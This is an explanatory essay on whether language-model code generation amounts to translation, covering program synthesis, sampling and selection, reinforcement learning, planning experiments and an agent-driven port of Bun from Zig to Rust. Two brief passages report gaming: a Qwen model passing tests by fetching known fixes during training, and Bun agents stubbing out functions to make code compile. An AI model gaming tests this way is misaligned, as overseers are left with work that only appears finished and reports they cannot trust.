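# Code Generation by Language Models as Translation: Where It Helps and Where It Fails in Software Engineering

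## What does it mean to call code generation translation?

Code generation is the automatic production of program source code. Since the early 2020s, the term has mostly referred to the use of large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next and can turn a request in ordinary English into a working program. People often describe this as translation from English into a programming language such as Python. Someone who translates a novel does not have to invent its plot. Calling code generation translation similarly implies that a model does well when somebody has already worked out what to build and how, and badly when it must work that out itself.

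Suppose a shop manager asks a programmer to remove the duplicates from a mailing list. The request leaves open whether "Ann@shop.org" and "ann@shop.org" are the same address, and whether the order of the list matters. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do. Here it could be: return a new list that contains each distinct address once, in order of first appearance, ignoring differences in capitalization.

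The *design* consists of the decisions on how the program will do this. One design compares every address with every other, which takes about fifty million comparisons for a list of ten thousand. Another sorts the list so that duplicates end up side by side, which is much faster but scrambles the order the specification protects. Yet another walks through the list once and keeps a set of the addresses it has already met, since a computer can look something up in a set almost instantly. The *code* expresses the chosen design in a programming language:

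```python
def remove_duplicates(addresses):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for address in addresses:
        key = address.lower()
        if key not in seen:
            seen.add(key)
            result.append(address)
    return result
```

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. An *oracle* is anything that can determine whether an output is correct, such as a set of tests or an older program that does the same job. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Researchers usually score models and agents with *hidden tests*, which are unavailable to the model while it works, and report a *solve rate*, the share of tasks where the code meets the pass criterion.

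Specifications go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Code Generation*, a Stanford lecture (Poesia, 2023), gives the example of sorting a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns the list 1, 2 for every input satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input. Similarly, if the specification for the mailing list requires only that the output have no duplicates, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

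### Compilers, synthesizers and language models

Computers have translated programs since the 1950s. A compiler takes code that a programmer has written in full and converts it by fixed rules into instructions a processor can execute. The code already specifies details such as whether to distinguish capital from lowercase letters, so the compiler doesn't have to infer them.

Program synthesis is more ambitious. In *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) define it as automatically finding a program that satisfies the user's intent, which may be expressed as a logical formula, input-output examples, natural language, a partial program or another program. A synthesizer typically generates candidate programs and searches for one that meets the constraints, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the program. Gulwani and colleagues report that a leading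 method of the time could explore a space of 10^79 programs, while finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard routine for computing a file's fingerprint, would require exploring a space of 10^5943.

Besides the search, it is also difficult to specify what the program should do. Early synthesizers required a complete formal specification, which was often as complicated to write as the program. Examples are easier to give but specify much less. FlashFill, Microsoft's synthesizer in Excel, can learn to turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J." from one example, but Gulwani and colleagues note that millions of its possible programs may fit that example, and most of them don't do what the user meant.

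In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes a synthesizer, which should discover how to perform a task, from a compiler, which only changes the notation. He calls the distinction blurry because some compilers also search for a faster way to do what the programmer wrote.

Language models do not fit neatly into the category of either compilers or program synthesizers. They take the kind of input a synthesizer does, such as prose, a few examples or half-finished code, which may be incomplete. They produce output more as a compiler does, writing the program piece by piece from start to finish without enumerating alternatives, but they lack the compiler's fixed rules for preserving meaning and the synthesizer's check against the constraints. A coding agent recovers part of that check by running tests, reading the errors and trying again, which amounts to a search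 guided by an oracle. "Translation" therefore describes a model answering a detailed request in one pass better than it describes an agent that spends hours revising its own attempts.

### Do models only recall known programs?

People who call code generation translation may be making any of three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. The most dismissive, the recall claim, is that models only map known descriptions to known code. Hüttel (2025) comes close to this claim in *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, describing the tools as a built-in repository of code examples with an easy means of retrieval. McKinney, a heavy user of coding agents, gives a milder version in *The Mythical Agent Month*, saying that agents are brilliant at cleaning up code and writing tests but struggle with subtle design problems, which often "have no precedent to pattern match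 against".

Hüttel also points out that even simple forms of synthesis are PSPACE-complete. Researchers expect every general algorithm for such problems to need time that grows exponentially with the length of the specification. Hüttel argues that English cannot make the problem easier, because the formal specification languages are in effect fragments of English. On standard assumptions, the PSPACE-completeness result rules out a fast machine that turns every specification into a correct program. But we can infer little from it about the programs people actually ask for, and human programmers face the same worst case.

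If the recall claim is right, models should succeed more often when their training data contained more similar programs. They should do well on common tasks in common languages and fail on new problems even when given a precise specification. Because the claim includes the word "only", a few confirmed cases of a model finding a method that nobody had published would refute it. Those cases would not refute the weaker claim that models do better on familiar problems, which is also true of programmers.

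### Does it help to supply the design?

The second claim, the supplied-design claim, is that a model is more likely to produce a correct program when someone else has made the design decisions. This idea is older than language models. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that "automatic programming", the generation of programs from a statement of the problem, was a glamorous name for programming in a higher-level language. His reason was that the user usually still had to specify the method of solution, not just the problem.

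In current practice, Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026), a guide from a computational biology group, similarly recommends writing down what users will want to do and what behaviour is acceptable before an agent writes any code, on the grounds that agents otherwise need frequent guidance. However, much of such a document is specification rather than design, and the two may help to different degrees. A clean test would have the same model write the same program twice, with identical specifications and hidden tests, but with the design supplied in only one of the attempts. If the claim is right, the solve rate should be higher with the design. The claim is wrong if the design makes no difference, or if it lowers the solve rate by tying the model to a poor plan. Because the claim is about degree, it may also hold for one generation of models and not for the next.

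If more detailed requests produce better programs, how detailed can a request become before it is itself a program? In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979) argued that the idea of instructing machines in English rests on a mistake about where the difficulty lies. Changing the interface between person and machine can increase the work for both, rather than just shifting a fixed amount from one to the other. He considered formal notation a convenience because a few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in prose. The naturalness of our native languages, in his view, is the ease with which we make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He thought Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial.

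In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, Gonzalez (2026) applies this argument to coding agents. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing agents, which comes with a specification that users can give to an agent to build their own version. She found that the specification contained database layouts, formulas and pseudocode. When she had the agent Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, a less common language, the result had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on the trivial task of creating an empty repository. By her count, though, the specification was a sixth as long as OpenAI's version of the program. That leaves much less to write if an agent can fill in the rest, but one trial in March 2026 is not enough to show whether agents can.

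*All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026) describes a more successful case, in which Breunig published a software library that contains no code, only a description and tests. Its five functions turn timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago", and he had working versions in seven languages. The functions are small and many existing libraries do something similar, so we would expect this success under the recall claim too.

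Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the most direct reply to Dijkstra in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*. Brooker grants that prose is ambiguous and symbols are powerful, but points out that almost all programs already start from natural language, because customers ask for them in it. People resolve the ambiguity in conversation, for example by asking whether "daily average" means the mean or the median, and a language model can take part in that conversation.

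the mean misleading, a customer may reply, and the model can revise the program on the spot. For work that demands exactness he expects programmers to drop back into formal notation. He also concedes that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and the conversation should continue, which is close to Dijkstra's original worry.

### Is writing code the hard part?

The third claim, which is strictly about software work rather than models, is that the hard part lies outside writing code. Its classic source, *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987), divides the difficulties of software into accidental and essential ones. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as a language that makes the programmer manage memory by hand. Essential difficulties belong to the software itself, "a construct of interlocking concepts" made up of data sets, the relationships among them, algorithms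 and function calls. Brooks wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what one wants to say ...".

Brooks concluded from this that removing accidental work can raise productivity only so far. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort and a tool removes all of it, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Removing half the work doubles productivity, but a tenfold gain requires that nine-tenths of the work was accidental, which he doubted.

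*Let's talk about LLMs* (Bennett, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Bennett cites Brooks's scheduling rule that five-sixths of the time on a software task goes to things other than coding. If so, a tool that cut coding time to zero would raise productivity by a factor of only 1.2. Bennett concludes that language models cannot deliver a tenfold improvement, and he would be surprised by a doubling in mature fields.

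The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the tool does none of the essential work. Brooks counted algorithms and data structures as essential, so a model that chooses to keep already-seen addresses in a set, rather than make fifty million comparisons, has done a little of that work, even in this trivial example. Recent writers tend to draw the line between essential and accidental work elsewhere. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) lists boilerplate, translation and some debugging among the accidental work that models reduce, and counts understanding users, negotiating tradeoffs and designing abstractions as essential. Calling these tasks essential does not settle whether models can do them, which is an empirical question.

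Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020) makes a different argument against the limit. He argues that nobody can estimate the accidental share because people never attempt the tasks that current tools make too painful. He describes querying his company's performance data, a job that would have been absurd in 1986, and estimates that the essential part was at most 1 percent of the complexity he had to handle. His examples show that guesses about the accidental share are unreliable, but they do not refute Brooks's narrower prediction that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, because they combine decades of progress in hardware, languages and libraries.

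If this bottleneck claim is right, making code easier to produce will lead to much smaller gains in finished, useful software, and most of the remaining failures will come from misunderstood needs and poor decisions. A tenfold rise in the output of good software would be evidence against the claim. So would models that reliably identify what people need, although the hard part would still lie outside the code and the models would have become good at it.

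### Four kinds of task

Evidence on these claims comes from tasks that differ in how much the requester has already decided.

| Task | What the requester supplies | What the model must work out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | The source code of an existing program | How to express it in another language or framework | The original program and its tests |
| Reimplementation | A program to match, without its source code | The design, and any behaviour not yet documented | The original program's outputs |
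| Checkable problem with no method given | A criterion for success | The method and the rest of the design | A test, a score or a proof checker |
| Vague request | A goal | What the program should do, and then everything else | Often only the requester's judgement |

In the mailing list example, a port would rewrite the Python function in another language. Even a port is not always pure translation, because C has no built-in set and porting to it requires a new design decision. In a reimplementation, the model could run the old program on lists it chose, and would have to discover by experiment that the program ignores capitalization. A checkable problem might be to remove duplicates from a list too large for memory, within a time limit, with no hint of how. The vague request is what the shop manager originally asked for. Solar-Lezama calls the two main difficulties in the lower half of the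 table "invention", discovering code that meets the requirements, and "intention", finding out what the user wants.

If the supplied-design claim is right, reliability should drop between ports and reimplementations, because that is where the design is no longer supplied. If the recall claim is right, the drop should come between familiar and unfamiliar programs, wherever they fall in the table, and the worst failures should be on checkable problems whose solution is new. If the bottleneck claim is right, vague requests should still cause trouble even after models have mastered the rest.

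Raw solve rates from the four kinds of task cannot show which of these predictions is right, because the tasks also differ in size and in how strict their tests are. A model that solves a short, original puzzle may fail to port a million lines of code. Comparisons that keep the program the same and change only the model's input are much more informative, but rarer.

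## How does a language model get from a description to working code?

A language model writes a program the way it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model takes the description and the code so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the code and begins the next step. For a description *d* and a program made up of the tokens t₁ to tₘ, the probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities at each step:

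P(t₁ … tₘ | d) = P(t₁ | d) × P(t₂ | d, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | d, t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

A short function shows how much can depend on one step. It comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published together with Codex, an early code model from OpenAI. The description asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. It gives three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should return 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should return 9 and [30, 13, 24, 321] should return 0. Suppose the model has got as far as `return sum(x for x in lst`. If the next token is an opening square bracket, the line may continue like this:

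```python
return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

This version takes every second number, starting with the first, and adds up the odd ones. If the next token is `if`, the line will probably end like this instead:

```python
return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)
```

That version ignores positions and returns 13 for the first example, but the mistake only shows up when the program is run. The prose also doesn't specify that positions are counted from zero, as in Python, but the examples show it. Someone who counted from one would pick out 8 and 1 and return 1.

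Chen and colleagues found that a single attempt by Codex at this function passed the tests with probability 0.17. The probability was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list, and 0.005 for one that unscrambles a string. Codex also had trouble with descriptions that chained many simple operations together. Longer programs have more places for errors. If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the program, a 500-token program would work about 61 percent of the time.

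### Many attempts and one answer

Because the choice of tokens is random, the same request can produce different programs, some right and some wrong. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures. Suppose 3 of 10 programs are correct. For k = 1 the estimate is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 it is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83, but it is biased. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

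Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with a hundred, though later models have passed both scores. To get the second result in practice, someone would have to find the correct program among the hundred. When a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions generated a hundred programs per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5 percent of the problems. When the researchers instead picked the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it passed for only 44.5 percent.

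Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found the same gap on a larger scale. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports where fixes are checked with the project's own tests, an open model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. On mathematical word problems, which come without tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98 percent of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a learned scorer, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate at most from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

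How good does the oracle have to be? Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, treats success as the probability that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the probability that it gets selected. Suppose a share p of the attempts is correct, and a checker accepts a share τ of the correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones. If the system submits one of the accepted programs at random, more attempts can raise its success rate only as far as

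τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a checker accepts every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones. Even with unlimited attempts, Codex's chance of ending up with a correct program would level off at 99, 80 and 9 percent for the three HumanEval functions above. On the hardest function, about ten in eleven accepted programs would be wrong.

Wrong programs can easily pass when there are few tests. A function that added up the *prime* numbers in even positions would pass all three examples given for the odd-number function, but it would fail on a list with 9 in an even position, because 9 is odd but not prime. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) therefore classes unit tests, which check small parts of a program, as imperfect checkers.

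Better selection can still raise a system's score considerably. OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system produced 10,000 candidate programs for each problem, and submitting 50 at random would have scored 156 points on average. The system instead grouped programs that gave the same outputs on inputs the model had generated, ranked the groups to choose its submissions, and scored 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

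### Running the code and repairing it

When a model makes several independent attempts at a problem, the later attempts don't use the results of the earlier ones. A coding agent chooses each action using the results of its earlier actions. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes this loop for agents such as OpenHands and SWE-agent. The model selects an action, and an ordinary program called the harness executes it and returns the result.

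For the odd-number function, the agent might first write the version that ignores positions. It then runs the three examples, and the harness adds a message to the model's input, alongside the description and the faulty code, showing that the first example gave 13 instead of the expected 12. The model still only assigns probabilities to the next token, but those probabilities now depend on how the program behaved, so a correction that selects every second number becomes more likely. The agent edits the line and runs the examples again. When all three pass, it may stop or write more tests of its own.

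On harder problems, an agent can use the loop to design a solution first and translate it afterward. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of how agents behave in different programming languages, found that agents sometimes solve a problem in Python before translating the solution into a less familiar language. On one contest problem, an agent running the model GLM spent 11 turns in Python, testing mathematical properties against a slow but reliable checker. It then wrote a Rust version that worked immediately. Writing the Rust version was close to pure translation, but the agent had first worked out the solution itself in Python.

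### Learning from code, then from test results

Chen and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Such training raises the probability the model assigns to the token that a programmer wrote next, whether or not the program worked. This fits the translation view well, because the model learns which code tends to accompany which description.

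Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to write code that passes tests. The model attempts a task several times, software runs the tests on each attempt, and the training procedure makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less so. *CodeMidas* (2026) lists CodeRL, from 2022, as an early system that used test results in this way. The reward can be as simple as 1.0 if all tests pass at the end and 0.0 otherwise, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe. Because the reward does not depend on resemblance to a human solution, an unusual program that passes gets the same reward as a conventional one.

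The Qwen team at Alibaba describes both stages of training in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team first trained the model to predict tokens in a mixture of text and code that included about 600 billion tokens of whole repositories. For reinforcement learning, the team needed tasks that a computer could check. It took bug fixes from GitHub and used an agent to rebuild each project so that a script could distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one. It also planted bugs in working projects, which yielded about 800,000 tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, in which some tests must change from failing to passing and others must keep passing, to catch repairs that break something else.

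During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model's average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns of the agent loop. In some attempts, the model passed the tests without doing the task, for example by fetching the known fix from the project's online history, until the team blocked the commands it used.

OpenAI's models show how far this kind of training could raise performance. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4o had a rating of 808, higher than 11 percent of competitors. The reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, reached 1,673 and 2,724, the 89th and 99.8th percentiles. During training, o3 also learned to check a fast program before submitting it, by writing a slow one that tries every possibility and comparing their outputs. OpenAI's engineers had built a checking procedure into o1-ioi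 by hand, but o3 scored 396 at the same Olympiad without a hand-built procedure, using only 50 submissions.

Generating code from a description is closer to search than to translation, although much of the search happens during training, which stores the results in the model's probabilities. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) explains that the starting model must already succeed some of the time, because if nearly every attempt fails, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing.

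Giving a model partial credit during training can help. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model learned to write programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. When the reward recorded only success or failure, a proof checker accepted 71.0 percent of the model's solutions to a code generation benchmark. When the reward also gave credit for the parts of the proof that worked, the checker accepted 93.5 percent. Training the model to imitate the benchmark's own finished proofs produced the worst results and left the model weaker than before training.

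Researchers disagree on whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve given enough attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites studies in which the trained model solves more problems than its starting model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that using the trained model's choice at about 4 percent of token positions, and sampling from the original model everywhere else, recovers 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Both papers mainly concern mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning can let models solve new problems in a task closer to programming, turning prose descriptions into formal specifications. Its model solved 96.3 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, up from 85.7 percent before reinforcement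 learning. It solved 33 problems that it could not solve before, and lost the ability to solve one.

Even if the sceptics are right, it does not follow that the model is recalling programs, because a program it produces once in hundreds of attempts need not be a copy of anything in the training data.

### Does it help to supply the plan?

The claim about supplied designs is easier to test, because researchers can give a model a plan and see whether its code improves. In an early experiment, *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a person or a model broke a problem into functions and wrote a short description of each. A code model then wrote several versions of every function, and software tried combinations until one passed the tests. If the model writes 16 versions of each of four functions, 64 in total, the software can combine them into 65,536 different programs.

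Parsel solved 25.5 percent of competition problems from the APPS benchmark, against 14.5 percent for earlier systems. With GPT-4, it raised the best result on HumanEval from 67 to 85 percent, but GPT-4 reached 81 percent without decomposition when generated tests were used to select among its attempts, so most of the improvement came from selection. When Codex had to turn the same plans directly into Python, it solved only 6 percent of a sample of 100 competition problems, so the plans by themselves helped little there.

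In a small trial with ten competition problems, a researcher experienced in such contests wrote the decompositions and solved five problems in six hours. GPT-3's decompositions led to two solutions, with eight attempts per problem. This suggests that planning was the weaker skill at the time, though the researcher could add tests and revise a plan after a failure.

Pseudocode, an informal outline that looks like code, did not reliably help models write programs. In *Assessing Code Generation with Intermediate Languages*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models to sketch a solution before writing the program. Averaged over the larger models, a sketch in plain prose raised the solve rate in C++ from 46.4 to 47.9 percent, while pseudocode lowered it to 41.1 percent. In Java, both helped slightly. A correct program in another language helped the GPT models far more than one they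 had written themselves, and raised their pass rate by 21.6 percent on average.

Two experiments repeat the test with much stronger models. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems. Each model worked once from the problem alone, once with its own written plan and once with an expert's explanation of the solution. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) tested passing plans from one model to another on 175 problems. The plans named data structures and operations but contained no code. The table gives solve rates in percent.

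| Model that writes the code | No plan | Its own plan | A plan from elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 83.1 (expert) | Hadhoud and colleagues |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.7 (expert) | Hadhoud and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 (GPT-5.6-Sol) | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 (GPT-5.6-Sol) | Wang and colleagues |
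| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 60.0 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | Wang and colleagues |

Models rarely improved much when they wrote their own plan first, but a better plan from outside added between 14 and 26 points. The benefit seems to come from the content of the plan rather than from the extra step. In the last row, a weaker model's plans lowered a stronger model's score. For contest problems, then, the supplied-design claim holds only if the design is better than the one the model would have chosen.

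Implementing a given design can still be hard. Of the most difficult third of the contest problems, GPT-5 solved 37.9 percent without the expert's explanation and 62.1 percent with it, so it still failed on more than a third when given the method. An expert judged 15 of 22 plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to be correct. Twelve of those led to programs that passed, while none of the seven faulty plans did.

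Both experiments probably overstate how much help current agents need. Hadhoud and colleagues allowed one attempt without tools, so the models could not run their code and repair it. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' optional thinking modes, which removed much of the planning they would normally do themselves before answering. Contest problems are also short and precisely specified, so the results provide little evidence about designing a large system.

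### Does complexity theory set a limit?

In *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, Hüttel expects that programming will not become obsolete, mainly because of the intractability results he cites. One comes from the logician Richard Statman, who in 1979 studied a very small programming language in which every program has a type, a formal description of what it takes in and returns. The type acts as a specification, and Statman proved that deciding whether any program has a given type is PSPACE-complete. Hüttel takes this to mean that a specification of size n requires on the order of 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, a computer performing a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years.

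These figures describe the worst case, and they apply to human programmers as well. Programmers still write working code because most useful programs have a structure that makes them far easier to find than the worst case. A model can also use that structure, whether learned from existing code or from its own successes and failures.

The theory allows for a tool that sometimes fails, and a proof checker can detect its failures, since checking a finished proof is usually much easier than finding one. The checker behind the 93.5 percent result in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* accepted most of the solutions and rejected the others. But a proof only establishes that the program meets its formal specification, and somebody still has to write a specification that captures what the users need. Hüttel sees the real use of natural language in the conversations where developers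 and users work out what a program should do.

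## How well do models port an existing program to another language?

Of the four kinds of task, porting leaves a model the least to work out, because the source code supplies most of the design and the port's output can be checked against the original program's. If models are good at translation and poor at design, porting should be among the tasks they do most reliably.

### How agents ported Bun from Zig to Rust

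Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and developers also use it to install packages, bundle code and run tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he had AI agents rewrite it in Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main account of the port and describes the whole procedure. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the port he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

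Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. In Zig, programmers must write the code that releases each piece of memory. If they forget, the program gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if it uses or releases a piece that was already released, it may crash. In Rust, the compiler inserts the release code and, in ordinary code, rejects programs that could use memory after its release. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year.

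He chose to port everything at once and keep the old structure, so that the Rust would look as if a machine had transcribed the Zig. The agents therefore had few design decisions to make, and the main ones concerned memory. Rust code must specify which part of a program owns a piece of memory and how long other parts may use it (its lifetime). Zig code does not specify this, so somebody had to work it out before the translation could begin.

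Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude which Rust construct should replace each common Zig pattern, and Claude wrote the decisions into a porting guide. Agents then traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it, which two other agents reviewed. The lifetimes went into a table for later agents to consult.

He then tried the method on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others checked it for differences from the Zig original and violations of the guide, and a fourth made the corrections. Later stages divided the work in much the same way. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

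One error that the reviewers caught came from Rust's automatic cleanup. The code called a library to close a channel to another process. The library kept the channel's memory address for later use, but Rust would have released the memory when the surrounding block of code ended. Zig releases nothing automatically, so a line-by-line comparison would not easily reveal the mistake, and the Rust version compiled without errors.

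When Sumner started the agents on all 1,448 files, they began interfering with each other within two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and their version control commands set aside, restored or discarded one another's unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once and produced 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of that code worked yet.

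The Zig version had been a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 separately compiled parts, called crates. The agents first had to rearrange code with circular dependencies. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through crate by crate. Some agents were too literal about the instruction to make everything compile, and replaced faulty functions with empty ones or wrote long comments to defend a workaround. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem went away within a few hours.

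The agents could not run Bun's tests until then. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same suite could check both versions. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the whole suite passed on all six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that he did not skip or delete any of the tests. The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

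Throughout the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work rather than fixing the code by hand.

### When the same line means something else

The port introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Bun's team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look nearly identical in the two languages but behave differently. One of them affected the server that developers use while building a website, which updates the page in the browser whenever they change a file. With names shortened, the Zig version was:

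```zig
if (framework.react_refresh) |rfr| {
    assert(try graph.insertStale(rfr.source) == expected);
}
```

The agents translated it into Rust like this:

```rust
if let Some(rfr) = &framework.react_refresh {
    debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&rfr.source)? == expected);
}
```

The first line means the same in both versions. If the project uses the refresh feature of React, a library for building web pages, the program continues and refers to the feature's settings as `rfr`.

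The second line calls `insertStale`, which adds a file to the server's record of what to update and returns the file's position there. If the call fails, `try` in Zig and `?` in Rust both return the error to the caller. The line then asserts that the position is the expected one, to catch programming mistakes.

In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function. A program has to work out a function's arguments before it can call the function, so it adds the file every time. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, an instruction that tells the compiler to generate code. In the debug builds that programmers use during development, the macro generates the check. In the release builds that users receive, everything between its brackets disappears, including the call that adds the file. Debug builds of Bun therefore worked, while in release builds some pages that used React failed to update and showed an error.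 A correct translation separates the two jobs:

```rust
let position = graph.insert_stale(&rfr.source)?;
debug_assert!(position == expected);
```

Translators of human languages call such pairs false friends. The German word *Gift*, for example, means poison.

Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced before the merge. Bun keeps a list of long file names and adds blocks of memory when the list fills up. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig version, but the placeholder in the Rust version set this to 64. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust checks whether a program stays within the bounds of a list, so Bun stopped with an error. The Zig version ran without such checks on macOS and Linux, so it would have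 written past the end of the list.

Keeping the old structure also limited what Bun gained from Rust. Rust does not enforce all of its memory rules in code marked `unsafe`, which programmers need for tasks such as handling a raw memory address from a C++ library. In July 2026 the port contained about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Sumner expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the code in a more typical Rust style, though Bun will always need some unsafe code because its JavaScript engine is written in C++. The port did help with memory leaks. When Sumner bundled the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the last Zig version.

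### Was the port a success?

Kelley, the creator of Zig, responded a day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig version. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team, so he was not a neutral observer either, and "unreviewed" ignores the reviewing agents and the code that Sumner read himself. But he is right about the tests. A passing suite shows only that the new version behaves as expected in the cases the tests cover. Old bugs that the tests missed can survive a port, and new bugs outside those cases go unnoticed, as the placeholder did. After the merge, Bun's team added 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous testing of its parsers with random input, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

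Kelley also argues that Bun could have had several of the advertised gains without leaving Zig. He notes that Zig supports the optimization behind the 2 to 5 percent speed increase, and that he had long advised Bun's team to use less of the Zig feature that inflated the program's size. Sumner's figures partly support this. The Linux version shrank by 18 megabytes between the last Zig release and July, but only 6.8 of those came from the initial rewrite, and Sumner attributes most of that 6.8 to overuse of the same feature. These objections concern whether the port was worth doing. Kelley accepts that agents could do it, writing that he had not thought the technology was ready, "But he did it".

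*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), by AkitaOnRails, who is not on Bun's team, defends the decision as understandable and well executed. It praises Sumner for planning the work in stages and correcting the process when agents misbehaved.

The unsafe code drew a different criticism in Ziggit's *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum discussion among Zig users. One participant argues that the money did not pay for a complete rewrite, because a traditional one would have produced typical Rust code. On this view, Bun has taken on more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and will have to pay again to remove it. This is a fair way to count the cost, although Sumner had planned the cleanup as a separate step from the start.

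Many people were using the port before its stable release. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the port since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a developer, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

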